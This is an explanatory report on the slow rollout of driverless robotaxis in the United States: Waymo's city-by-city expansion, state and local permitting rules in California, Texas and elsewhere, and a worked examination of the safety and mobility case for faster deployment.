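# Delayed deployment of autonomous vehicles in the United States: regulation, labour politics and public acceptance

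## Robotaxi services and where they run in the United States

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver in it, and some newer models have no steering wheel. Passengers order one through an app, as they would an Uber or a Lyft. In December 2026 the largest American operator, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 15 cities, all in the South and West. New York, Boston, Washington and Chicago had no such service. State legislatures, city councils and federal agencies each have some power to allow or block the cars. Companies that point to low crash rates are in dispute with officials who want more evidence or more local control, and with drivers who fear for their work.

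### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Many cars on sale today have driver assistance that can hold a lane and keep a distance from the car in front, but the person at the wheel must keep watching the road and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), sold to private owners, is driver assistance despite its name. A robotaxi uses an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions without relying on a human to take over at the wheel. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from level 0 to level 5, with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 and robotaxis at level 4. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because driver assistance can switch off and leave a confusing road to the driver, while a robotaxi's system must at least bring the car to a safe stop.

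A robotaxi's operating area is defined by the streets, speeds and weather for which the company has designed its cars and in which the authorities let them drive themselves. Waymo kept its passengers on city and suburban streets until November 2025, when it began taking certain paying riders on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles after more than a year of freeway tests with employees and their guests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Weather can temporarily close an area. In May 2026, Waymo stopped service in five cities because of the danger of flooded roads, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

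Robotaxi operators employ remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot settle on a course, usually without steering it. Waymo cars in California stopped for this help 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times for every 100 rides, according to data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle safety, that its remote staff occasionally drive a car themselves to move it after a crash or around an obstacle. Two Tesla robotaxis crashed at low speed while being driven this way, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

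### From a first visit to paid rides

Waymo (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that it would bring its service to Las Vegas, and its cars began driving there the same day. The launch followed the usual order, which starts with mapping, as Wessling (2025) explains in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*. The robotaxis later use the map to keep track of their position.

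The company then tests its cars with a safety driver on board, who can take control, to check how the system performs on local streets. It repeats this stage for each new type of vehicle. In July 2026, when thousands of its cars were already driverless, it was still testing the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a person on board. In the months before a launch, its staff also work with local first responders so that they know how to deal with a car that has no driver.

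The next stage is to run the cars without a safety driver. On 8 July 2026 Waymo (2026) said that driverless cars would soon start running in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only employees as passengers. The first members of the public rode in Las Vegas, by invitation, on 14 September, a little over ten months after the first drive. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* describes this as the company's first venture into Nevada. In late October Waymo had still not opened the Las Vegas service to everyone.

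That last step, from invited riders to anyone with the app, took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, seven in Orlando and 33 in San Antonio. Service to airports and on freeways comes later still, each with its own tests. When Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

All of this is the company's own practice. Some states also require a permit for driverless tests, paid rides or both, so the company's timetable there depends on the regulator's.

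### From Phoenix to 15 cities

Google took on a self-driving car project in 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in late 2016, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to BGR's *Waymo Is Expanding Its Robotaxi Fleet To These Major US Cities*. Growth was slow at first, and in August 2025 the company was serving five places: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Waymo, 2025). It added Miami next, then opened to public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February 2026. Five more cities followed by mid-September.

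Published counts of Waymo's cities differ mostly because they date from different months. Waymo counted ten commercial metropolitan areas on 24 February, in *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville became the 11th in April, but The Next Web still reported ten in June; Quartz (2026) listed all 11 in July. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) already gave 15 in mid-August, presumably including the four cities that had no public riders yet. Waymo counted 14 on 1 September, in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later.

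Sources differ on how many areas Waymo serves. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on the same day that Waymo counted 14 cities. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, also reported 13 areas on 17 November and attributed the information to the company. The counts may differ because they are based on different boundaries for metropolitan areas.

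The table lists the 15 cities where the public could ride by autumn 2026. The dates come from Waymo's announcements. Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, so the last column gives Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger relayed.

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone | Cars on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | before 2026 | over 500 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | by August 2025 | before 2026 | over 1,200 |
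| Los Angeles | by August 2025 | before 2026 | over 900 |
| Austin | by August 2025 | through Uber only | over 300 |
| Atlanta | by August 2025 | through Uber only | over 200 |
| Miami | by February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | over 200 |
| Orlando | 24 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | over 50 |
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 100 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | over 50 |
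| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | dozens |
| Nashville | 7 April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | over 100 |
| Denver | 1 September 2026 | by invitation in October | dozens |
| San Diego | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | newly opened |
| Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | newly opened |
| Las Vegas | 14 September 2026 | by invitation in October | not yet open |

### The size of the three main services

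In early December 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis, served six airports and gave half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 6 December. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company aimed for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Unless the December figure badly understates the fleet, Waymo was still far from the first target with less than a month to go.

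Waymo's public figure for weekly paid rides stopped rising after March 2026. FutureSearch traced the company's statements and found 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. In mid-November a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million", although Waymo had added five cities since the spring. Ridership may have grown without changing that rounded figure, and state data show some growth in California. Hubbard puts Waymo's rides there at about 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September, the busiest month on record.

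Comparing the September number with the national figure also suggests that California accounted for up to 70 percent of Waymo's rides. The fleet estimates support this, since they put about half of the cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Several of the newer cities on the list had only a few dozen each.

The figures for Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox are registrations and permits, which count cars allowed to drive rather than rides taken. In June 2026 The Next Web still called Tesla's Austin service small; it used converted Model Y cars with steering wheels and pedals. By December, Faisal writes, Tesla had expanded fast in Texas and Florida with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, and had passed Waymo in the number of robotaxis registered in Texas. Bloomberg estimated in September that Waymo had around 500 cars in Texas, which gives a rough idea of how many Tesla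 needed to pass it.

Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards were written for vehicles with these controls, so Zoox needs an exemption from NHTSA. In June it was waiting for one that would let it charge for rides. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026) that Zoox was charging passengers in Las Vegas by mid-September. By December its vehicles were also available there on Uber's app.

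The three companies' markets overlap in Las Vegas. Nevada's transport regulator approved up to 8,000 robotaxis in Clark County, which includes the city, over the following 12 months. Tesla may run up to 5,000, Waymo up to 1,000, and Uber up to 1,000 with its partners Zoox and Motional, 蕃新聞 reported. If Tesla reached its limit, it would have more robotaxis in the county than Waymo had nationwide.

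### Places without service, and the meanings of delay

In June 2026 Waymo was inviting people in 30 American cities and regions to sign up for news of its service. By December, 15 of them had public rides. The other 15 did not: Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore, Washington, Pittsburgh, Charlotte, Chicago, Detroit, Minneapolis, St. Louis, New Orleans, Seattle, Portland and Sacramento. People on both sides of the debate speak of delay in such places, but the causes are quite different from one place to another.

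The law can forbid robotaxi service either by banning cars without a human driver or by providing no permit that a company could apply for. In August 2025, for example, Waymo listed Washington, D.C., among the cities it would "soon" serve, but in November 2026 the city council split 3–3 on a proposal to create permits for driverless tests, so the city still had none to issue.

A company may instead be waiting for an authority to decide whether to grant it a permit, as Zoox was in June 2026. Zoox could already demonstrate its vehicle on public roads under an exemption that NHTSA granted in August 2025, but it could not charge fares.

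A robotaxi service can also shrink after it launches. On 17 November 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways across the country after a California regulator barred its cars from freeways in that state, CNA reported in *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). The ban covered Los Angeles but not Phoenix, where Waymo itself chose to stop freeway rides.

Finally, a service may be allowed but not yet offered, because the company has not finished its tests, lacks the cars or prefers to start elsewhere. Sacramento waited first for permission and then for the service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cleared Waymo's cars to drive there in November 2025, along with the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo also needed approval from the Public Utilities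 Commission to carry passengers, and the commission did not approve the expansion until mid-August 2026, nine months later. San Diego, which the same approval covered, had its first public riders about two weeks after that. Sacramento still had no public rides in December, although Waymo had the permits it needed.

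## How states and cities permit or block robotaxis

Waymo needed two approvals, both from state agencies, before it could carry passengers in Sacramento. By custom, the federal government regulates the design and equipment of vehicles, while states license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write traffic law. Cities manage kerbs and local streets. In *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that driverless cars blur this division because the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job.

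### Why a car that meets federal standards may still need a driver

A robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet every federal standard and still be illegal in a state that requires a driver, because those standards do not determine whether a car may travel with nobody at the wheel. A company whose vehicle has no manual controls, such as Zoox, needs a federal exemption even in a state that allows driverless cars.

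Some state rules assume that a vehicle has a driver. California requires passenger carriers' vehicles to undergo a 19-point inspection designed for ordinary cars, including checks of windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors, adjustable front seats and speedometers. Zoox's vehicle has none of these, so the company had to ask for exemptions, as Baker (2026) explains in *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal by a member of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

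Traffic codes raise harder questions, such as who counts as the driver, who gets the ticket and whether the passenger needs a licence. In 2019 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes, offered answers in its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act. Under the act, a company declares itself to the state as the legal driver of its cars and is responsible for their traffic violations. The state registers an automated car only if a company has taken on this role, and it can revoke the registration if the company does not meet safety or legal standards. States have adopted the act unevenly, according to Buckley and colleagues.

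### From express permission to silence

Texas law treats the software as the driver when it is engaged. In the wording of a 2025 amendment from the Texas Legislature, "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle". For years the state imposed few other requirements. A 2021 law, listed in TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*, exempted vehicles designed only for automated driving from state equipment rules meant for human drivers. Companies needed no separate state authorisation to run a driverless service, and Waymo opened in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio without it.

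Senate Bill 2807, which Texas passed in 2025, requires any company that carries passengers or goods commercially in automated vehicles to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The company must also file a plan for first responders with the state's public safety department, insure and register its vehicles, and fit them with a device that keeps data for retrieval after a crash. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police, lists these conditions. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state could not enforce the new authorisation requirement until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the detailed rules came into force, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. When enforcement began, TxDMV also opened an online process for complaints about serious safety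 concerns, according to its announcement, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

Arizona and Florida also expressly permit driverless cars. A June 2023 state-by-state table in the study by Buckley and colleagues shows that both allow deployment, require insurance and base the need for a human operator on the car's level of automation. Kentucky passed a similar law in 2024. Its sponsor, Josh Bray, had tried to count distracted drivers on his way to the state capitol one morning and gave up at 24, according to Stateline's *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024). The law requires owners to file a safety and communication plan that police can use.

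Other states grant permission in stages. California's statute requires a company to apply for approval and lets the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set whatever requirements it finds "necessary to ensure the safe operation of autonomous vehicles on public roads"; the department's regulations set out the stages. Pennsylvania also supervises testing closely. As of October 2024, a company there needed a letter of authorisation, renewed every year, and normally had to keep two trained people in the car. To test with only one, it had to show that this person had 200 hours' experience with automated vehicles, half of them on public roads. The state could suspend a company's tests after a crash that caused serious injury or death, even if the crash involved someone else's car running the same driving software.

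A third group of states requires a human driver. New York's traffic law, for example, requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism while the car is moving. The June 2023 table lists Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont as states that allowed only testing, and only with an operator in the vehicle.

Fifteen states do not appear in the table, apparently because they had no statute on driverless cars. They include Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon, where Waymo has yet to start service in Baltimore, Minneapolis, St. Louis and Portland. Driverless cars are not banned just because a state has no statute on them, but companies there have to guess how the police and courts would answer the questions that the model act tries to settle.

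The number of states that permit driverless cars depends on what is counted. The table lists 23 states that allow deployment, three of them for commercial use only. RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), an opinion piece, counted 25 state statutes in May 2024, covering 56 percent of the American population. In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills, and Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia enacted laws, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road* (2025), which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Much of this legislation only updated definitions. In July 2026, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) counted 19 states that require the same insurance coverage for automated vehicles as for ordinary cars.

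Lists of driverless-car laws can also miss the most important rule. The state table in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), from the insurers' research institute IIHS, leaves out general motor vehicle codes, which contain rules like New York's. A legislature has to act to remove such a rule or to fill a gap in the law, and few did so in 2026. By early May, bills to widen the use of driverless cars had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, after opposition from labour groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Congress had not passed federal legislation either.

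### What California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on the state's roads. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for a deployment permit. Under rules revised in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for cars and other light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

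A company applying for a deployment permit must define the area where its cars will operate. The department issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the company must apply again before it enlarges the area. A late-2025 draft of the revised rules also required the company to certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside the approved area, and to fit a recorder that stores at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

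Under the 2026 revision, companies must report more data to the department, including system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, as well as collisions and miles driven. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When a car with no driver commits a moving violation, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer.

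The department can suspend or revoke a permit if something goes wrong. For test permits, the draft rules required 15 days' notice, or none if public safety required immediate action, and gave the company 60 days to demand a hearing. The revised rules also let the department limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in certain weather. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the freeway ban on Waymo was a restriction of this kind.

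### What the Public Utilities Commission approves

To charge for rides in California, a company with a DMV deployment permit also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi operators as charter-party carriers, the legal category that also covers limousines. The commission has pilot programmes, in which companies carry passengers for free, and deployment programmes, in which they may charge fares. Each type has one version with a safety driver and one without. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV's 2026 revision left these requirements unchanged.

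To charge for driverless rides, a company must hold the DMV permit, insure its cars and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach staff during a ride and what the company will do if, for instance, a hostile person approaches the car. These measures must also work for passengers with disabilities. The commissioners vote on a company's first application. Later changes that materially affect the safety plan, including a larger operating area, go to the commission's staff, who check them against rules the commissioners have already set.

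The California Public Utilities Commission requires data on the service as well as the cars. Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) says that the commission's 2020 decision on paid rides called for reports on empty miles, electric vehicles and how companies charge them. A decision in November 2024 set new reporting requirements. The public learns from these reports how many rides Waymo gives in California and how often its cars stop for remote help.

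Waymo has been through the commission's process four times. The dates below come from CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved the latest expansion.

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from application to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | by December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
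| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Waymo caused about a quarter of the nine-month wait in Sacramento and San Diego, part of the last expansion, by taking 68 days to apply to the commission. In 2024 and 2025 it had applied within nine days. After Waymo applied for the last expansion, staff took three months to ask for more information on how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protects riders during large disruptions. Waymo replied in two weeks, and approval took another three months.

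A company's authority from the commission to carry passengers lapses automatically if the DMV suspends or revokes its permit. How the company gets that authority back has been less clear. A 2018 decision on the pilot programmes required the commission to determine that service was safe to resume, while the 2020 decision on paid rides only ruled out reinstatement before the DMV had acted. In September 2026, Baker proposed letting staff restore the authority once the company had shown that it had fixed the problem, and refer difficult cases to the commissioners. Waymo had asked for staff to have this power. Local branches of the Service Employees International Union wanted reinstatement to require approval from local agencies as well, but the proposal did not include this.

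### What cities can and cannot control

Many states bar their cities from regulating driverless cars, which lawyers call pre-emption. The June 2023 table lists 17 such states, including Texas, Florida, Tennessee, Colorado and Pennsylvania. Pre-emption does not always help the companies. Illinois, also on the list, required an operator in the car, and Chicago could not have overridden that requirement with a local ordinance to allow robotaxis.

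Cities in California also have no veto, although the table does not mark the state. Several asked for one before the commission's 2020 decision. The commission refused because it feared "a patchwork of local regulations" that would complicate trips between cities, Streetsblog California reported.

San Diego's public transport agency, the Metropolitan Transit System, raised the issue of local control again when Waymo applied to expand there. It warned that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as evidence, and argued that cities should have a say in whether the service came at all. The commission's staff rejected the protest without deciding whether the agency was right. They wrote that road safety was a matter for the DMV, that local control was a policy question for the commission's open rulemaking, and that their own task was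 to check the passenger safety plan. This is consistent with the commission's procedure, but it meant that a local body had no way to contest Waymo's arrival in San Diego specifically.

The transit agency also regulates San Diego's taxis, and a committee that advises it on them objected that robotaxis would escape local oversight. The committee was right about the law, because the state classes robotaxi operators as charter-party carriers, and a city's power over taxi licences does not extend to them. On 14 September 2026, two weeks after the first public rides, the city council unanimously asked state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the call in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless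 vehicles continues*, 2026).

Cities keep control of the kerb, which gives them some influence over where cars can wait, pick up and drop off. They may also receive information about testing. California's draft rules required companies to tell local authorities which roads they would use for driverless tests, when the tests would start and how many vehicles would be involved. Pennsylvania passes a company's notice of testing to any affected municipality that asks for it.

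Airports have much more power, because a robotaxi company in California needs the consent of each one it wants to serve. Until 2026 the commission allowed driverless airport rides only in its deployment programme. Baker proposed allowing them in the pilot programme too, once staff had given written notice that service could start. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the commission then voted 5–0 for a rule that dropped its own approval step but still requires the airport's agreement.

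California has also given local officials new powers in emergencies. Under the DMV's 2026 rules, they can temporarily bar driverless cars from an area, and companies must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes of being notified. Senate Bill 1246, a 2026 state law, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

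## The case for faster deployment

Waymo waited 198 days for California's latest approval. Washington's transport department has failed for nearly four years to create a permit process, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*. Supporters of faster deployment argue that such waits lead to deaths, because human drivers keep causing crashes that automated cars would have avoided. These supporters include robotaxi companies and their trade association, organisations of blind and disabled people, some physicians and free-market economists. They also expect robotaxis to carry people who cannot drive and to make travel cheaper, and some suspect that opponents are protecting their own incomes.

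### Deaths and injuries on the road

In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Thirty percent of them died in crashes that involved a drunk driver, and 29 percent in crashes that involved speeding. Jeff Farrah told a Senate committee that automated cars "do not drive distracted, angry, impaired, or tired" (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). He heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox and Uber.

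Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña, told the same hearing that the company's cars had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) said of the 40,000 road deaths a year, "we believe it does not have to be this way." Some physicians treat the crash figures as a public health matter, including Jonathan Slotkin, whose December 2025 New York Times essay, cited by Farrah, is titled *The Data on Self-Driving Cars Is Clear. We Have to Change Course*.

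### The cost-of-delay argument

If an automated car is safer than the average driver, each mile it drives in place of a person prevents some harm on average. A regulator who holds the cars back until they are nearly perfect gives up that benefit in the meantime. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked in 2016, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" Waiting may also slow the cars' improvement, since their software learns from driving.

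An early formal answer came from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy that admits automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran the comparison through 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

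| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First cars on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | by 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles driven | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

After 2040 the cars are about equally safe whether they were introduced early or late, so the gap from then on comes from how many are on the road. Late introduction narrows the gap somewhat because buyers trust the cars more, but it does not close it.

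The early policy saved more lives over the long term in every future the researchers tried. It also did so over the first 15 years in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. These results depend on the assumptions the researchers chose, since no robotaxi service had a crash record in 2017. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

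Waymo has since reported an injury-crash rate 82 percent lower than that of human drivers on comparable roads. If that figure is right and also holds for deaths, Waymo's cars already pass the 75 percent test in the RAND study, which treated waiting for that level of safety as a harmful delay. Supporters of faster deployment would then no longer have to defend allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers.

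Later estimates of lives saved vary in quality. Farrah cites an estimate by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that replacing 1.3 percent of California's drivers with automated cars could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022. California had 4,169 road deaths in 2023. At that rate, 1.3 percent of three years' deaths is about 163, so the estimate is plausible only if the cars replace unusually dangerous drivers. The group's larger estimate, that replacing 13 percent of drivers could have saved 1,342 lives, is close to the result if automated cars cut those drivers' share of deaths by 80 percent.

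### What 800 robotaxis would save in a year

*Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports the defeat of a bill that would have let each company run 200 robotaxis in Washington. Four companies could have run 800.

If each car drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 43.8 million miles a year. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.53 deaths over that distance. A fleet with an 80 percent lower death rate would save about 0.4 lives a year, or one life every two and a half years.

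The daily mileage is realistic. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 140 miles per car per day for a fleet of 4,000. The death rate is slightly out of date. It fell from 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the first six months at 1.12. With the 2025 rate, the fleet still saves about 0.4 lives a year.

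The 80 percent reduction is the least certain input to the estimate for deaths, because it comes from injury crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones. The table also applies it to injuries.

| Harm | Rate for human drivers | Expected over 43.8 million miles | Prevented by an 80% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, national rate for 2025 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| People injured, national rate for 2024 | 74 per 100 million miles | 32 | 26 |
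| Crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo's benchmark | 0.21 per million miles | 9 | 7 |
| Crashes with any injury, Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 per million miles | 165 | 132 |

The last row is much higher than the national injury figure for several reasons. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate for injuries unreported to the police and counts a crash once for each vehicle involved, so a two-car collision counts twice. For a fleet of this size, avoiding about seven serious crashes a year is a more tangible benefit than saving a fraction of a life.

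### Why the argument depends on growth

Robotaxis will save many lives only when they do much of a city's driving. Washington, D.C., had 47 road deaths in 2024. If robotaxis took over half of all driving there and cut deaths on those miles by 80 percent, they would save about 19 lives a year. The same change nationwide would have saved about 14,700 of the 36,640 people who died on the roads in 2025, but it would take about 30 million cars, each driving 150 miles a day, and Waymo has a little over 4,000.

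A short delay at the start can lead to many more deaths if it pushes back all the growth that follows. Suppose a service would save 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in four successive years. If it starts a year late, it saves only 1, 10 and 100 by the end of the fourth year. That is 1,000 fewer lives saved, although the service would have saved only one person in its first year.

This reasoning fits a national ban much better than one city's refusal. While Washington has no service, Waymo can keep improving its software in 15 other cities, and the cars it would have used in Washington can carry passengers in Houston or Denver, where they may prevent about as many crashes. A local delay does great harm only if it also slows growth elsewhere. Peña argues that it does, because differing state rules create uncertainty and slow investment.

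Human driving may also become safer during the wait, which would leave fewer deaths for robotaxis to prevent. Annual road deaths fell by almost 4,400 between 2023 and 2025, while robotaxis drove a tiny share of the country's miles. Among car and light-truck occupants killed in 2024 whose seat-belt use was known, nearly half were unbelted. The law professor Smith (2026) urged senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* to also care about traffic safety "when we’re not discussing automated driving".

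### Extra traffic and the risk of a backlash

The worked example assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. Some will instead replace bus or train journeys, and others will be driven empty between passengers. Washington's cycling association raised the issues of congestion and empty miles in its testimony on the bill (WABA, 2026).

Let *h* be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the fleet's distance, and *r* the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving. The fleet prevents *rh* deaths and, with a death rate 80 percent lower than that of human drivers, causes 0.2*h*, so the net saving is (*r* − 0.2)*h*. For the 800 cars, this is 0.39 lives a year if every mile replaces human driving, 0.14 if half do, and zero if a fifth do. Empty robotaxi miles can replace human driving too, since rideshare drivers also drive empty between fares.

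The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supported the Washington bill, concedes in its *Testimony* (2026) that mass adoption may increase total driving, and recommends congestion charges. For the near term, it cites an estimate that even 2,400 robotaxis would make up less than 0.5 percent of the cars in the city at midday. That is a good answer on congestion, but it also limits the safety benefit supporters can claim, because by the method above 2,400 cars would save a little over one life a year.

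A crash could also turn the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash, even against a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than waiting would have. She therefore favoured a policy "somewhere in between" allowing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near perfection. If starting a year earlier brought a 10 percent chance of a ten-year halt, the expected loss would cancel the gain. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, but it should be smaller for safer cars, so supporters of early deployment have a reason to want strict safety checks.

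### Mobility for people who cannot drive

Robotaxis could be most useful to people who don't have a car. Farrah told the Senate that 25.5 million Americans have disabilities that limit their travel, by the US Department of Transportation's estimate, and that more than 7.6 million have significant vision impairment. The National Federation of the Blind, the American Council of the Blind and the United Spinal Association have joined industry groups in a coalition for federal legislation.

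Supporters of faster deployment base their case partly on how existing services treat disabled passengers. People with disabilities use Uber and Lyft less than the general public does. The Institute for Progress says one reason is discrimination, such as drivers refusing guide dogs. A driverless car has no driver to refuse a guide dog. Waymo's app also works with screen readers, and a rider who cannot see the car can sound its horn to locate it.

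Wheelchair users need different vehicles, and the Institute for Progress wanted the law to require companies to provide them as their fleets grow. A revised version of the Washington bill set a deadline for this, as Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

The largest economic estimate comes from a study for the National Disability Institute, cited by Farrah, which found that wider use of automated vehicles could lead to 4.4 million jobs for people with disabilities. This figure is hard to accept at face value. It equals about one in six of all people with a travel-limiting disability, including children and retired people, and transport is only one of the barriers to work.

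The case for access does not depend on that number. Greater access reduces the calculated safety benefit, because a blind person's new trip replaces no human driving and so adds a small risk. Most people would still count the trip as a benefit.

### Fares and waiting times

Supporters expect fares to fall because a robotaxi has no driver to pay. Farrah cites a 2020 study that found shared automated fleets could cut a household's transport costs by up to $5,600 a year. Few households spend that much on taxis, so most would probably have to give up a car to save that amount. The figure is a forecast for a mature industry and is of little use for estimating fares in 2026.

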